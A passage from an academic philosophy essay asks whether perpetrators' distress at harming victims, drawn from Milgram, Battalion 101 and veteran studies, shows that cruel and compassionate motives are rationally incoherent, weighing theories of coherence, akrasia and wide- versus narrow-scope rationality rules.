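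In *Perpetrator disgust as the embodiment of guilt in morally complex cases* (2024), Jessica Sutherland accepts that context shapes perpetrators' disgust but thinks it can carry moral meaning of its own, especially in people who are not perpetrators in the traditional sense. The historian Kim Wagner agrees with Munch-Jurisic that physical discomfort rarely made anyone stop, but questions how she defines a perpetrator. Munch-Jurisic replies to both in *Motivation and moral psychology in perpetrator disgust* (2024), and separately addresses an issue several of her critics share, whether an emotion brings its own motivation.

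One of Munch-Jurisic's own cases helps the critics. A prison guard in Texas who worked on executions began to have strong physical reactions. He carried on for some time, explaining the reactions to himself in different ways, but shortly before retirement age he found he could not do it any more. Munch-Jurisic can say that he stopped because of how he interpreted the feeling, and that another man might have interpreted it differently. That seems right, but without the feeling he might have had nothing to interpret.

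### Strain in obedient people and in veterans

Stanley Milgram's volunteers were also far from typical perpetrators. In the baseline experiment in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), 40 men believed they were giving electric shocks to a learner in another room whenever he got an answer wrong. The learner was an accomplice who received no shocks. The switches went up in 15-volt steps to 450 volts. At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and soon afterwards he stopped answering. If a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue.

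The men sweated, trembled, stuttered, groaned, and dug their fingernails into their flesh. Fourteen had fits of nervous laughter, and three had uncontrollable seizures. All 40 went to at least 300 volts, and 26 of them, or 65 percent, went all the way to 450.

Milgram's results therefore support step 1 and show again that severe strain can accompany complete obedience. They are harder to use for step 2, because the men may have been sorry for the learner, afraid of being responsible for a death, or miserable at having to defy a scientist. Perry and colleagues (2020) examined Milgram's unpublished records and found that volunteers who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to stop than those who had doubts. This suggests that concern about his pain moved some of them. But few of the volunteers can have wanted to hurt him, so their conflict, like Erdemović's, was not between cruelty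 and compassion.

*The Impact of Reported Direct and Indirect Killing on Mental Health Symptoms in Iraq War Veterans* (Maguen and colleagues, 2010) used screening data from 2,797 American soldiers. Forty percent said they had killed someone or been responsible for a death. These soldiers had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, more alcohol abuse, more anger and more trouble in their relationships, even after the researchers adjusted for how much combat they had seen. In an earlier study of 1,200 men who had served in Vietnam, Maguen's group also linked killing to violent behaviour. A third study, published in 2012, found that Vietnam veterans with more experience of killing had about twice the odds of suicidal thoughts (odds ratio 1.99), but the confidence interval ran from 1.07 to 3.67, so the true difference could be small.

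These associations come from people's reports of their own past, and a veteran who is already depressed may dwell on a killing that another man would hardly mention. A soldier who kills is also usually in danger himself, and statistical adjustment for combat cannot entirely remove the effect of that danger. The studies make it likely that killing adds to distress for many people, but they do not show whether pity, guilt, horror or fear is responsible.

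Clinicians have tried to isolate the moral part of this distress as moral injury, which means lasting psychological harm from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates one's own moral beliefs. Williamson, Stevelink and Greenberg (2018) combined 13 studies in *Occupational Moral Injury and Mental Health* and found that exposure to such events accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in post-traumatic symptoms, 5 percent in depression and 2 percent in suicidality. These effects are modest, and they cannot show that distress after killing is usually moral, because the definition includes only cases in which the person thinks something wrong happened.

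Munch-Jurisic, who now studies moral injury, finds that these veterans often express guilt and remorse much more clearly than the perpetrators in her book. Some seem to improve when they help the people around them. Their distress has led them towards other people rather than more violence, but they are also at home, where no officer needs them to kill again.

### Fighters who enjoy it

Other fighters describe killing as a pleasure. The psychologists Roland Weierstall and Thomas Elbert developed an interview to measure what they call appetitive aggression, an attraction to violence for its excitement. The interviewer asks, for example, whether it is exciting to make an opponent really suffer, or whether someone who got used to being cruel wanted to be crueller. Each of the 15 items is scored from 0 for total disagreement to 4 for total agreement, for a maximum of 60. Researchers have validated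 the interview with more than 1,600 former combatants, including Ugandan child soldiers and perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide.

*Analyzing the microfoundations of human violence in the DRC* scored fighters in the Democratic Republic of the Congo on their agreement with items that included enjoying other people's stories of how they had killed and becoming sexually aroused by killing. Scores ran from 11 to 52, so even the lowest scorer did not totally disagree with every item, and the highest averaged about 3.5 out of 4 per item.

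Weierstall, Elbert and their colleagues also think that this attraction can arise instead of trauma. The evidence comes from a survey of former child soldiers in northern Uganda, reported in *When combat prevents PTSD symptoms*, and from a study of former combatants in Burundi, reported in *Violent Offending Promotes Appetitive Aggression Rather than Posttraumatic Stress*. If they are right, the link Maguen found between killing and later symptoms does not hold for everyone who kills.

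These findings all depend on what fighters tell an interviewer. A man who wants to look tough may exaggerate the thrill and keep quiet about his nightmares, and a few men like that would be enough to make enjoyment seem protective. Or the fighters who were least troubled from the start may have been the ones who came to enjoy fighting. The scale also covers quite different things. *When combat prevents PTSD symptoms* reports that all the items were related to a single underlying trait, but that this trait accounted for only 32 percent of the variation in the answers. A man who gets carried away in battle but would never hurt a prisoner could get a moderate score.

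But these people probably weren't all boasting. Independent evidence from the Holocaust suggests that some killers enjoyed themselves. Edward Westermann's *Drunk on Genocide* describes SS men and policemen drinking in celebration, sometimes during the executions. Munch-Jurisic, who recommends the book, thinks Browning was too ready to assume that the policemen of Battalion 101 drank to cope.

### Getting used to killing

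Most of Browning's policemen did not start out like that, and he was shocked by how quickly they changed. In their testimony they remembered Józefów in detail but could not tell the later massacres apart. Browning thinks their brutality was an effect of the killing, not its cause. The men divided into a core of increasingly enthusiastic killers who volunteered for firing squads, a larger group who shot when they had to, and a small number who refused or avoided shooting.

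Lieutenant Gnade moved far across that range. In the autumn of 1941 he put his men on a night train out of Minsk so they would not have to help shoot the Jews they had brought there from Hamburg. At Józefów he behaved much like the other officers. In a passage that LitCharts quotes, Browning relates that a few weeks later, in a forest outside Łomazy, Gnade tormented Jews for his own entertainment while he waited for others to finish digging their grave. Browning calls him the most ruthless and sadistic killer in the battalion. Captain Hoffmann, by contrast, kept having stomach cramps, which Browning attributes at least partly to the killing. He could have used them to get away, but he hid them from his superiors because he wanted to keep his command.

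Munch-Jurisic compares the fading of perpetrators' distress with the way nurses and doctors learn not to gag at a bad smell. A nurse who treats burned children will probably stop shaking after a few months, and she may care about the children as much as she ever did. So when a perpetrator's distress fades, he may have lost an empathic motive, or he may never have had one and have merely got used to blood. Gnade's behaviour at Łomazy suggests that by then little was left to restrain him. It is harder to tell how much restraint was left in a policeman who only stopped vomiting.

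People who feel no distress are the simpler problem for the five-step argument. If a fighter enjoys making others suffer and sleeps well afterwards, step 1 is false of him, and there is no distress from which to infer an opposed motive in step 2. A defender of the argument could reply that the fighter's compassion is buried. That may be true, but the defender would need other evidence of it, such as a prisoner the fighter secretly let go. If the defender assumes that everyone has buried compassion, whether or not they ever feel distress, then the argument does not depend on distress.

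People whose distress fades are a problem for step 4, according to which the agent can remove the incoherence by giving up the harmful motive. Some of the policemen seem to have removed it by ceasing to mind the killing. If having opposed motives made them incoherent at Józefów, then they were less incoherent a few months later, when they had killed many more people and hardly thought about it. The same could happen to the guard. After his tenth beating, his hands may be steady and he may eat a good dinner, and an argument based on his nausea would no longer apply to him.

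## When opposed motives are incoherent and when they are only opposed

Suppose the guard's distress does come from pity. He wants the prisoner to suffer and also wants him not to suffer, and he beats him anyway. Then steps 1 and 2 of the argument hold. Step 3 is the further claim that anyone with two such motives is incoherent.

Most philosophers who write about rationality would deny that opposed desires are incoherent merely because they conflict. Suppose you want to go to the dentist because your tooth hurts, but also want not to go because the drill will hurt. The conflict is unpleasant, but you have made no mistake. You would be incoherent if you believed that your appointment was today and also that it wasn't, or if you intended to keep it and also to spend the whole day at home.

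A belief is meant to be true, and two contradictory beliefs can't both be true. An intention settles what you will do so that you can plan around it, and you can't plan around both going out and staying in. A pro tanto desire can be outweighed, so it doesn't settle what you will do. When you sit down in the dentist's chair, your wish to be elsewhere has been outweighed, but you had good reason for it and you probably still have it.

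Desires for things people want for their own sake can also conflict without being incoherent. If two strangers are drowning and you can reach only one, you will want to save each of them, and neither wish is a means to anything else. The problem is that you can't reach both, and someone who advised you to stop caring about one of them to make your desires consistent would have misunderstood it.

### Philosophers who think desires can clash

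Some philosophers, including Simon Blackburn, hold that the demand for consistency applies to desires too. Fullhart and Martinez reach a similar view in *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability* (2023) from a general definition of coherence, on which a set of attitudes is coherent if there is a logically possible world where all of them are satisfied and the agent still has exactly those attitudes. A belief is satisfied when it is true, and an intention is satisfied when the agent carries it out. Contradictory beliefs are incoherent because both can't be true in any possible world.

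The condition that the agent's attitudes stay the same covers cases where an attitude is missing. For example, the would-be medical student believes he must now intend to take the entrance exam to get in, but he does not intend to take it. In any world where he gets in and this belief is true, he does intend to take the exam, so he no longer has the attitudes he started with.

On this definition the guard looks incoherent, since the prisoner cannot both suffer and not suffer, but so does everyone with a toothache. Fullhart and Martinez answer with the example of someone at a party who wants to leave because he has to get up early and wants to stay because he is having fun. He ultimately wants to be rested and to have fun, and there are possible worlds in which he gets both. Desires count as incoherent only when they conflict and neither serves a further desire.

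Under this definition, a guard who pities a prisoner but beats him to get a name is coherent, because he could in principle get the name without the beating. A guard is incoherent if he wants the prisoner to suffer as an end in itself and also wants him spared for the prisoner's sake. The five-step argument is about the second guard, so the definition supports step 3.

That support depends on whether conflicts between ultimate desires are incoherent, and Fullhart and Martinez's example does not settle this. They imagine someone who desires sleep more than fun and also fun more than sleep. Hardly anyone would defend ranking the same two things in opposite orders, but none of the guard's motives is by itself an overall ranking. Fullhart and Martinez also offer another way to avoid the incoherence, on which a desire is satisfied when its object is in fact desirable. The guard would then be coherent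 if the beating and the sparing could each be desirable in some respect.

Marino (2009), in *On essentially conflicting desires*, argues that desires which could not possibly all be fulfilled are common, and that they are no worse for a person than desires which merely happen to conflict. A father watching his two daughters play each other in a tennis final might want each of them to win, which is impossible. Someone on a riverbank who can save only one of two drowning strangers might want to save both, and with a longer rope that might have been possible. The father doesn't seem any more confused than the person on the riverbank, since each has two wishes and knows that one will go unfulfilled.

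Someone might reply that the father only wants each daughter to be happy, which is possible. Marino discusses this kind of reply, in which people who seem to want contradictory things really want different aspects of them. But if it shows that the father's desires are coherent, a similar reply may show the same for the guard's. Perhaps he wants the prisoner to be humbled and also to be free of pain. Only an unusually pure cruelty, directed at the pain and at nothing it might express or achieve, would rule out every reply of this sort.

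Verdejo (2020), in *Norms for pure desire*, defends consistency with the example of Theresa, who is very well informed about politics. She sincerely says that she wants Britain to leave the European Union and also wants it to remain, and she can give convincing reasons for each. Her friends stop taking her seriously on the subject, and Verdejo thinks they are right to, because a rational person has to be sensitive to how the contents of her desires are related. For example, someone who wants a wall to be green but denies wanting it to have a colour seems not to understand what she wants.

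Theresa's friends may have taken her to be saying what she wanted on balance. If she had said that part of her would be glad to leave and part would be sorry, they would probably have kept listening. The guard also understands what he wants. He knows that the prisoner can't both suffer and be spared, which may be why the night is so hard for him.

### Worsnip's test

In *What is (in)coherence?* (2018), Alex Worsnip proposes that a set of attitudes is incoherent if, by their nature, anyone who holds them together is disposed to give one up when fully aware of them. This test does not depend on what would satisfy a desire. Someone is fully aware of his attitudes if he knows and consciously believes that he has them, without deceiving himself or compartmentalizing them. He need not realize that they break any rule. The set can also include the lack of an attitude, such as not intending something.

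In one of Worsnip's examples, you know that your friend's partner is cheating on her, and you intend to tell her. You believe that today is your last chance and that you would have to call her, yet you don't intend to call. This is easy to imagine if you avoid thinking about the intention and the phone call together, perhaps because you dread the conversation. It is much harder to imagine if you announce that you intend to tell her, that calling today is the only way, and that you have no intention of calling. That would sound like a joke, and if you meant it, we would conclude that you only wish you could tell her.

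On Worsnip's view, part of what makes something an intention is that it tends not to survive this sort of awareness. People can violate the rule, but usually only when they fail to consider their attitudes together. A wish can survive, because you can go on wishing that you had told your friend, with nothing wrong with the wish, while knowing that you will never call.

We can apply the test to the guard by imagining that he sees both of his motives clearly and says, "I want him to suffer, and I feel sorry for him and want him not to." This is a horrible thing to hear from a man holding a stick, but it makes sense. It doesn't sound like a joke, and we have no reason to suspect that he doesn't really want one of the two. If he says the same thing on the next two mornings, he still wants both. Nothing about wanting requires him to be disposed to give one up.

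But if he said that he intended to beat the prisoner tonight and also intended not to touch him tonight, we would ask which one he meant. If he saw no need to choose, we would doubt that he had decided anything.

### Why finding it hard is not enough

A defender of step 3 could point out that the guard finds it hard to keep both motives. He is sick and can't eat, and he probably can't keep both for long. Many of the policemen of Battalion 101 seem to have had the same difficulty.

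But Worsnip's test requires more than difficulty. Two attitudes are not incoherent just because one person has a quirk that prevents him from keeping both. Even a difficulty that everyone shared would not be enough unless it came from the nature of the attitudes. Fink's *What (in)coherence is not* gives an example of a disposition with the wrong source. A man who is afraid of becoming obese notices that he intends to eat sugar and also intends to eat butter, and he is disposed to drop one of the intentions. The pressure comes from his fear, and someone without that fear could coherently intend to eat both.

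The guard's nausea is like the fear. It may push him to stop wanting to hurt the prisoner, or to stop pitying him, but he could have both desires without feeling sick. Suppose Blair is right that every human is born with an aversion to signs of distress in others. That would be a fact about human biology, and it would explain why people find it hard to combine cruelty with pity. But a creature without the aversion could still want a prisoner to suffer and also want him not to. So the distress that starts the five-step argument can't by itself establish step 3, however common it is.

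People can also be incoherent without feeling torn. In *Attachments and the moral psychology of internal conflicts*, Rodogno (2017) imagines someone who discovers that her beliefs are inconsistent but doesn't care, or quickly rearranges them, and so is never in conflict with herself. Rodogno thinks inner conflict arises when the things a person is attached to threaten each other. An academic who loves both her work and her children, and has too little time for both, becomes anxious and irritable. She snaps at the children, resents her husband and then feels guilty, perhaps without realizing that her attachments are the cause. She feels torn but has made no error of logic, and if she were less attached to her work, the lack of time might only make her tired.

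On this account, the guard's distress may show how much he cares about the prisoner, or about not being the kind of man who beats prisoners. But a person can care deeply about two things that conflict without being incoherent.

### Objections to the test

Objections to the test affect the guard in different ways. Fink points out that becoming aware of some combinations of attitudes destroys them. Suppose you intend to fix your car but don't believe that you intend to. Once you notice this, you do believe it, so nobody can find out whether you would have kept the combination. Fink argues that if Worsnip simply declares such combinations coherent, he will miss some that are incoherent. For example, you might also intend to believe that you intend to fix the car if you do intend to fix it.

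Worsnip could loosen his idea of awareness so that it no longer involves belief. But then, according to Fink, anyone who has an attitude without believing that they have it would be incoherent. Forming that belief would give them another attitude that they would have to believe they have, and so on without end. The only realistic way to be coherent would be to have no attitudes at all.

This is a serious problem for a general definition of incoherence, but it does not arise for the guard, who can become aware that he pities the prisoner and still pity him.

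Fullhart and Martinez object that the test has the explanation backwards. When people notice that they hold contradictory beliefs, they drop one because they realize that they can't both be true. The incoherence explains the disposition, so the disposition can't be what incoherence consists in. They still think the test is useful for recognizing incoherence. In his 2021 book *Fitting Things Together*, Worsnip claims only that the disposition is common to all incoherent attitudes and to no others. Way (2022), reviewing the book, suspects that the test is too strict. If the guard believes that today is Thursday and that the inspector comes on Thursdays, then on thinking about it he would be disposed to conclude that the inspector is coming. By this test, he seems to be incoherent even if he never thinks about it, though many philosophers deny that people must draw every conclusion that follows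 from their beliefs.

That kind of objection cannot help step 3, because a milder test would be even less likely to classify the guard as incoherent. It would help a defender of the argument more to show that the test misses some incoherent people, as Daoust (2023) argues in *Structural Rationality and the Property of Coherence*. He relies on an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, published in 1983, about a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, outspoken and bright, studied philosophy, and cared about discrimination as a student. Participants judged whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement.

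Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so a person can't be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. More than 80 percent of participants nevertheless ranked "feminist bank teller" as more likely, even when the researchers made them compare the two descriptions directly. They knew what they had judged and were comfortable with it. If their judgements were incoherent, as most philosophers would say, people can be fully aware of their incoherent attitudes and feel no pressure to revise them, and this might be true of the guard too.

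The guard's desires might be incoherent, but someone would have to say which rule he breaks. The participants in the Linda experiment broke a rule of probability that anyone can check by counting bank tellers. The corresponding rule for the guard would have to forbid opposed desires, and the person with the toothache breaks that rule too. *The Essence of Structural Irrationality* (Fink 2023) proposes that attitudes are irrational together if they obviously can't all succeed. Fink applies this theory to beliefs, intentions and preferences, but he avoids saying when an ordinary desire succeeds, which he calls a tricky issue. So his theory doesn't show that the guard's two desires are irrational together unless someone adds an assumption about what desires aim at.

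### Hitting hard, hitting lightly and not hitting

Opposed motives can also combine into an orderly set of preferences. Suppose the guard can strike the prisoner hard (A), strike him lightly (B), or refrain (C). Each option has an invented score for each motive, with refraining set at zero, and what he wants on balance depends on the sum.

| | Strike hard (A) | Strike lightly (B) | Refrain (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
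| Harmful motive | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Empathic motive | −10 | −3 | 0 |
| Sum | −2 | 1 | 0 |

The harmful motive favours striking hard (A), then striking lightly (B), then refraining (C), and the empathic motive favours the reverse. But their combined scores are −2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, so the guard prefers striking lightly to refraining, and refraining to striking hard. He can act on that ranking and explain it. Both motives affect his choice, because he would strike hard without the empathic motive and leave the prisoner alone without the harmful one.

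The result doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let *w* be the weight of empathy as a multiple of its weight in the table, so that striking hard scores 8 − 10*w*, striking lightly scores 4 − 3*w* and refraining scores 0. The guard prefers to strike hard if *w* is below 4/7 (about 0.57), to strike lightly if it is between 4/7 and 4/3, and to refrain if it is above 4/3. At half the table's weight, the scores are 3, 2.5 and 0, and at double the weight they are −12, −2 and 0. He could move gradually from one ranking to the other without ever being incoherent, because numbers always form an order, apart from ties.

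The example refutes the claim that opposed motives must produce incoherent preferences, even though people's motives may not add up this way and no instrument measures pity. The formula for Crockett's experiment, in which people weighed money against electric shocks, has the same structure. Someone who would deliver a shock for £10 but not for £5 has opposed motives, but both choices are consistent with a single minimum price between those amounts.

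The guard in the table may also feel sick about what he did. A light blow frustrates his empathic motive by 3, so he may lie awake over it even though it was what he most wanted to do. His preferences are coherent, though most people would find them appalling.

### Preferences that go round in a circle

Now suppose the guard prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scores could produce these preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

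Worsnip describes how a person might get into such a state. A philosopher is deciding what to do on Saturday. He would rather work on an article than volunteer at a homeless shelter, since the article matters and he can stay in his pyjamas. He would rather volunteer than watch television, because it would be callous to choose television over helping the homeless. But he would rather watch television than write, since he is tired and nobody is morally required to finish an article. Each comparison brings different considerations to mind, and he never looks at all three options together.

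The guard could do the same. He prefers a hard blow to a light one because the light one seems half-hearted, and a light blow to none because letting the prisoner off seems weak. But when he compares a hard blow with none, he pictures the injuries and would rather leave the prisoner alone.

A corrupt sergeant who knew about these preferences could make money from them. Suppose the guard has orders to strike hard, and the sergeant will change the orders for a fee of 1, which each improvement is worth to the guard:

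1. The guard prefers refraining to striking hard, so he pays 1 to change from A to C.
2. He prefers striking lightly to refraining, so he pays 1 to change from C to B.
3. He prefers striking hard to striking lightly, so he pays 1 to change from B to A.

He is back where he started and has lost 3, and the sergeant can begin again. The sergeant could not do this to the guard with the scores in the table. If the fees were small enough, that guard would pay to move from A to C and from C to B, then turn down any further offer.

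Philosophers call this a money pump, and many doubt that the lost money is what makes the preferences irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the loss is nearly always hypothetical, and that only someone who knew the victim's mind could cause it. A guard who never meets such a sergeant has the same preferences and presumably the same fault. The argument is also limited in scope. Daoust knows of no argument that people can be exploited this way for acting against their own judgement or failing to intend the means to their ends.

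The fault is easier to see without the money. The guard has to strike hard, strike lightly or refrain, and whichever he does, he prefers another option. Fink uses this to explain why circular preferences are bound to fail when one of the options has to happen. Fullhart and Martinez add that preferring one thing to another roughly means judging it better. If A is better than B and B is better than C, then C can't be better than A, so at least one of the guard's three judgements must be false.

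Worsnip's test gives the same result. Once the philosopher holds all three options clearly in mind, he will feel pressure to change something. If he feels none, he has pro tanto desires for the article, the shelter and the television and has not yet formed a preference among them.

Opposed motives may make circular preferences more likely, because they give a person more to think about in each comparison. But preferences can be circular without them. A guard who had never felt pity could prefer one method of beating to a second because it is quicker, the second to a third because it is quieter, and the third to the first because it is less tiring.

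### Other attitudes that would make the guard incoherent

The guard's two motives could also become part of an incoherent set if he formed conflicting intentions. Suppose he intends to beat the prisoner on Thursday and then, out of pity, also decides to leave him alone that day, without giving up the first plan. He swaps a shift to be on duty, and promises the chaplain that nothing will happen. He can't carry out both intentions, and each undermines his preparations for the other. If he had only wanted both, he could have waited until Thursday to see which desire was stronger.

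He would also be incoherent if he intended an end but refused the means to it. Suppose he intends to beat the prisoner on Thursday and believes he can do so only if he now intends to swap his shift, but out of pity he does not intend to swap it. As Fullhart and Martinez point out, this incoherence depends on his believing that he needs the intention now. If he thinks he can arrange the swap tomorrow, he can coherently put off deciding. And if he gives up the plan for Thursday, he can keep his harmful motive and still be coherent.

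Some philosophers think a similar rule applies to desires, so that people who want an end, and notice that something is a means to it, should want the means at least a little. Worsnip calls this rule bogus, but the guard could follow it anyway. He wants the prisoner to suffer, so he would have some desire to pick up the stick, and he wants the prisoner spared, so he would also have some desire to put it down. He would have more opposed desires, but he would still be coherent.

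Akrasia is more controversial. Most philosophers would call the guard incoherent if he intended to beat the prisoner while judging that he shouldn't, or if pity led him to intend to spare the prisoner while judging that he should beat him. But people seem able to act against their judgement knowingly. A man can go on indefinitely saying that he ought to apologize but isn't going to, which is a difficulty for a test based on what people find hard to sustain. Worsnip responds that incoherence comes in degrees. In his view, anyone who makes such a judgement has some disposition to act on it, but other things can block the disposition, so akrasia is a milder case of incoherence than intending an end and refusing the means.

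Fullhart and Martinez are inclined to deny that akrasia is incoherent, because the judgement can be true while the agent carries out the opposite intention. They concede that they would have to change their minds if judging that one ought to do something always involved intending to do it. But the incoherence would then lie in the guard's contradictory intentions.

In each of these combinations, the guard could remove the clash by dropping any one of the clashing attitudes, though philosophers disagree about whether all the ways of doing so are equally rational. In each, he has not only wanted things but also ranked his options, made a plan or judged what he ought to do. To show that he is incoherent, an observer would therefore need to know his preferences, plans and judgements, and his nausea is a poor guide to any of them.

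Changes in behaviour are not much better evidence. Dražen Erdemović refused to shoot any more prisoners after killing for most of the day, but his preferences may have stayed the same throughout. He may have wanted first to stay alive and second to spare the prisoners, and refused once his comrades' support made him think he could do both.

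## Why neither coherence rules nor behaviour show which motive is mistaken

Even if the guard is incoherent, he could remove the incoherence by giving up either his harmful motive, as step 4 says, or his pity, just as Ravi could drop either of his beliefs about taxes. A defender of step 4 therefore needs a reason for the guard to keep the pity and give up the cruelty, and might look for one in the rules of coherence or in a long record of his behaviour.

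Philosophers have mostly debated these rules in connection with akrasia, or going against one's own judgement.

### Two guards who go against their own judgement

In a hypothetical case, two guards, Marsh and Doyle, each want to hurt a prisoner and also pity him. Marsh judges that he ought to spare the prisoner but intends to strike him. Doyle judges that he ought to strike him, because he has always believed that prisoners deserve it, but he pities this one too much to form the intention.

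Both guards break the rule against akrasia, which philosophers state in two ways:

- Narrow scope: if you believe that you ought to do something, then rationality requires you to intend to do it.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that, if you believe that you ought to do something, you intend to do it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses the difference in symbols. If B stands for believing that you ought to do something, I for intending to do it, and R(...) for "rationality requires", then the narrow-scope rule is B → R(I) and the wide-scope rule is R(B → I). Under the narrow-scope rule, anyone who has the belief is required to have the intention. The wide-scope rule forbids only having the belief without the intention, so a person can satisfy it either by having the intention or by not having the belief.

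The guards can comply in these ways:

| | Marsh (judges he ought to spare, intends to strike) | Doyle (judges he ought to strike, does not intend to) |
|---|---|---|
| Wide scope | Intend to spare, or stop judging that he ought to | Intend to strike, or stop judging that he ought to |
| Narrow scope | Intend to spare | Intend to strike |

If Marsh comes to intend to spare the prisoner, he also has to drop his intention to strike. If Doyle stops believing that he ought to strike, the narrow-scope rule no longer applies to him, but he never did what it required while he had the belief.

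John Broome, the most influential defender of wide scope, adds the condition that the rule covers only people who believe it is up to them whether they do the thing. Heinzelmann's *Rationality is not coherence* quotes this condition. The condition gives Marsh another way to comply. He can still judge that he ought to spare the prisoner, and still intend to strike, if he comes to believe that he has no choice. A policeman at Józefów who thought the shootings were wrong could have satisfied Broome's rule by persuading himself that he had to shoot, even though Major Trapp had just told him that he didn't.

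So the wide-scope rule does not support step 4, because it allows Marsh to resolve his conflict by deciding that the beating is fine, and Doyle to resolve his by picking up the stick.

The narrow-scope rule does favour one motive over the other, and in Marsh's case it gives the result that a defender of step 4 wants. But it requires each guard to intend whatever he already judges he ought to do. Doyle judges that he ought to strike, so the rule requires him to intend to strike, and only his compassion prevents him from intending it. If the rule is correct, his compassion makes him irrational.

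### The would-be killer and the cleaver

Many philosophers find that result unacceptable, and a similar worry first led some of them to wide scope. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts an example that Stephen Darwall discussed in his 1983 book *Impartial Reason*. Jo intends to kill Jay in the most violent way possible and believes that way is with a cleaver, but does not intend to use one.

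Jo is irrational because she intends to kill Jay violently but does not intend to use the cleaver, which she believes is necessary. At the time, many philosophers held that all of a person's reasons depend on her desires or ends, and cases like Jo's could be used to argue for this view. If Jo is irrational for not intending to use the cleaver, the argument goes, she must be ignoring a reason to use it. Only her plan to kill Jay violently could have given her this reason, so people's ends give them reasons.

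If that were right, Jo could give herself a strong reason to attack someone with a cleaver just by adopting a horrible enough plan. Darwall replied that Jo can be irrational without ignoring any reason. She has broken a rule of coherence, but that rule doesn't determine what she has reason to do. She could satisfy it either by deciding to use the cleaver or by deciding not to kill Jay.

Perhaps Jo keeps away from the cleaver because the thought of it makes her sick. Then her aversion makes her incoherent, and if she got over it while keeping her plan, she would become more coherent and Jay would die. Anyone who says cruelty must be the mistake because it is part of an incoherent set has to explain why the same reasoning does not count against Jo's aversion.

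A wide-scope rule may still allow some reasons for cruelty. Suppose Doyle's upbringing has left him unable to give up the judgement that he ought to strike. He can then satisfy the rule only by intending to strike. If he has a reason to be coherent, and if a reason for an end is also a reason for any means necessary to it, then he has a reason to intend to strike. Kieran Setiya makes an argument of this form. Broome rejects the principle about means, and Michael Bratman replies that people have no reason to satisfy the rule when they cannot change the attitudes involved.

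The argument can also be reversed. If Doyle could give up his judgement that he ought to strike but really cannot form the intention to do so, then giving up the judgement is the only means left, and he has a reason to do that instead. On this line of thought, what he has reason to do depends on which of his attitudes is harder to change. Both lifelong prejudice and lifelong tenderness can be very hard to change.

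### The case for narrow scope

Even so, narrow scope has serious defenders. Way's *The Symmetry of Rational Requirements* discusses two, Mark Schroeder and Niko Kolodny, who object that the wide-scope rule treats very different changes of mind as equally good.

Schroeder's example is rationalization, which means giving up a belief about what you ought to do because you are not going to do it anyway. Marsh sees that he is going to beat the prisoner, so he decides that he has no duty to spare him. He then satisfies the wide-scope rule, just as he would by putting down the stick. Munch-Jurisic described something similar in perpetrators who decided, after killing, that their victims had deserved it. It seems perverse to say that a man who rationalizes is as rational as one who follows his conscience.

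Kolodny argues more generally that people can become coherent without doing anything rational. If a bolt of lightning knocks out one of my two contradictory beliefs, I am no longer in an irrational state, but I have not reasoned my way out of it. He thinks the rules of rationality should tell people how to revise their attitudes. Under the test he proposes, a rule can leave open which of two clashing attitudes to change only if a person could reason from either one to changing the other.

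For Kolodny, reasoning means forming or revising attitudes on the basis of the content of other attitudes. Doyle can reason from the thought that he ought to strike to an intention to strike. To reason his way to giving up that thought, he would have to start from his lack of an intention, which has no content to reason from. He could reason from the belief that he lacks the intention, but the test allows him to use only the attitudes that clash. The wide-scope rule therefore fails the test, leaving only the requirement to form the intention.

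Way accepts that rationalization is worse than following one's conscience, but he denies that this refutes wide scope. Rationality also depends on what people base their attitudes on. Someone who believes a true and well-supported claim only because he wishes it were true is not being rational, even if his beliefs fit together perfectly. So there must be principles about good and bad bases in addition to the wide-scope rule, and Marsh's rationalization violates one of them, because the fact that he is going to strike the prisoner is no evidence that he is allowed to.

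Schroeder anticipated a reply like this. He says that if a second rule stops Marsh from dropping his judgement, Marsh can obey both rules only by forming the intention, and wide scope has turned back into narrow scope. Way answers that the second rule only stops Marsh from dropping his judgement for a bad reason, so he may still drop it for a good one.

Way thinks Kolodny's test demands too much. Suppose Marsh knows that he ought to spare the prisoner. He is still akratic, and the wide-scope rule still forbids his combination of attitudes. But the rule passes the test only if he can reason his way out of something he knows, and rationality surely doesn't depend on that. Way also objects to a stricter version of the rule, under which Marsh must intend to spare the prisoner because he judges that he ought to. Marsh might instead put down the stick because he has just seen how frightened the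 man is. The stricter rule would count this as a failure, although he has done what he thought he ought to, and for what looks like a good reason.

 

Way's replies work well against Schroeder, and they also help Doyle. "I can't bring myself to do it" is a poor basis for giving up the judgement that he ought to strike. But if Doyle asks himself why he can't, he may notice that the prisoner is terrified and has done nothing to deserve a beating. On one account Way considers of good bases for giving up a judgement, Doyle can rationally drop his because of these facts if they are a genuine reason against it. Whether they are depends on the prisoner and what he deserves, which no rule of coherence can settle.

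### A compromise, and a guard with no judgement at all

Demircioglu (2024), in *A Hybrid Account of Structural Rationality*, tries to keep what is right in both views. On this account, an akratic person, who doesn't intend to do what he believes he ought to do, always makes rational progress by becoming coherent, but some ways of doing so are better than others. People expect someone who believes he ought to quit smoking to form an intention to quit, because that is part of what such a belief is like. They expect nothing in particular of someone who merely lacks the intention. So a smoker can become coherent by dropping the belief, but if he forms the intention instead, he also acts in keeping with his belief.

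On this account, Doyle makes some progress if pity leads him to give up his judgement, but he would be more rational if he decided to strike. This may fairly describe how well his attitudes fit together, but it is no evidence that his pity is a mistake, because the ranking would be the same whatever he believed he ought to do.

Demircioglu treats contradictory beliefs differently. If I believe something and also believe its opposite, dropping either belief is equally rational. The guard's case in the five-step argument is more like this than like Doyle's, because the argument attributes two opposed motives to the guard but no judgement about what he ought to do. If those motives are incoherent together, even a narrow-scope rule doesn't determine which one he should give up, unless someone adds that he sides with one of them.

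Adding judgements does not always help either. Heinzelmann discusses Agamemnon, who believes that, all things considered, he ought to sacrifice his daughter and also ought not to. The rule against akrasia requires him to intend both to sacrifice her and not to, and another rule forbids contradictory intentions. He can satisfy both rules by giving up one belief, but the rules do not determine which. A guard who thinks he owes it to his comrades to join in a beating, and owes it to the prisoner not to, could be in the same position. Heinzelmann concludes that rationality is better understood as responding to reasons.

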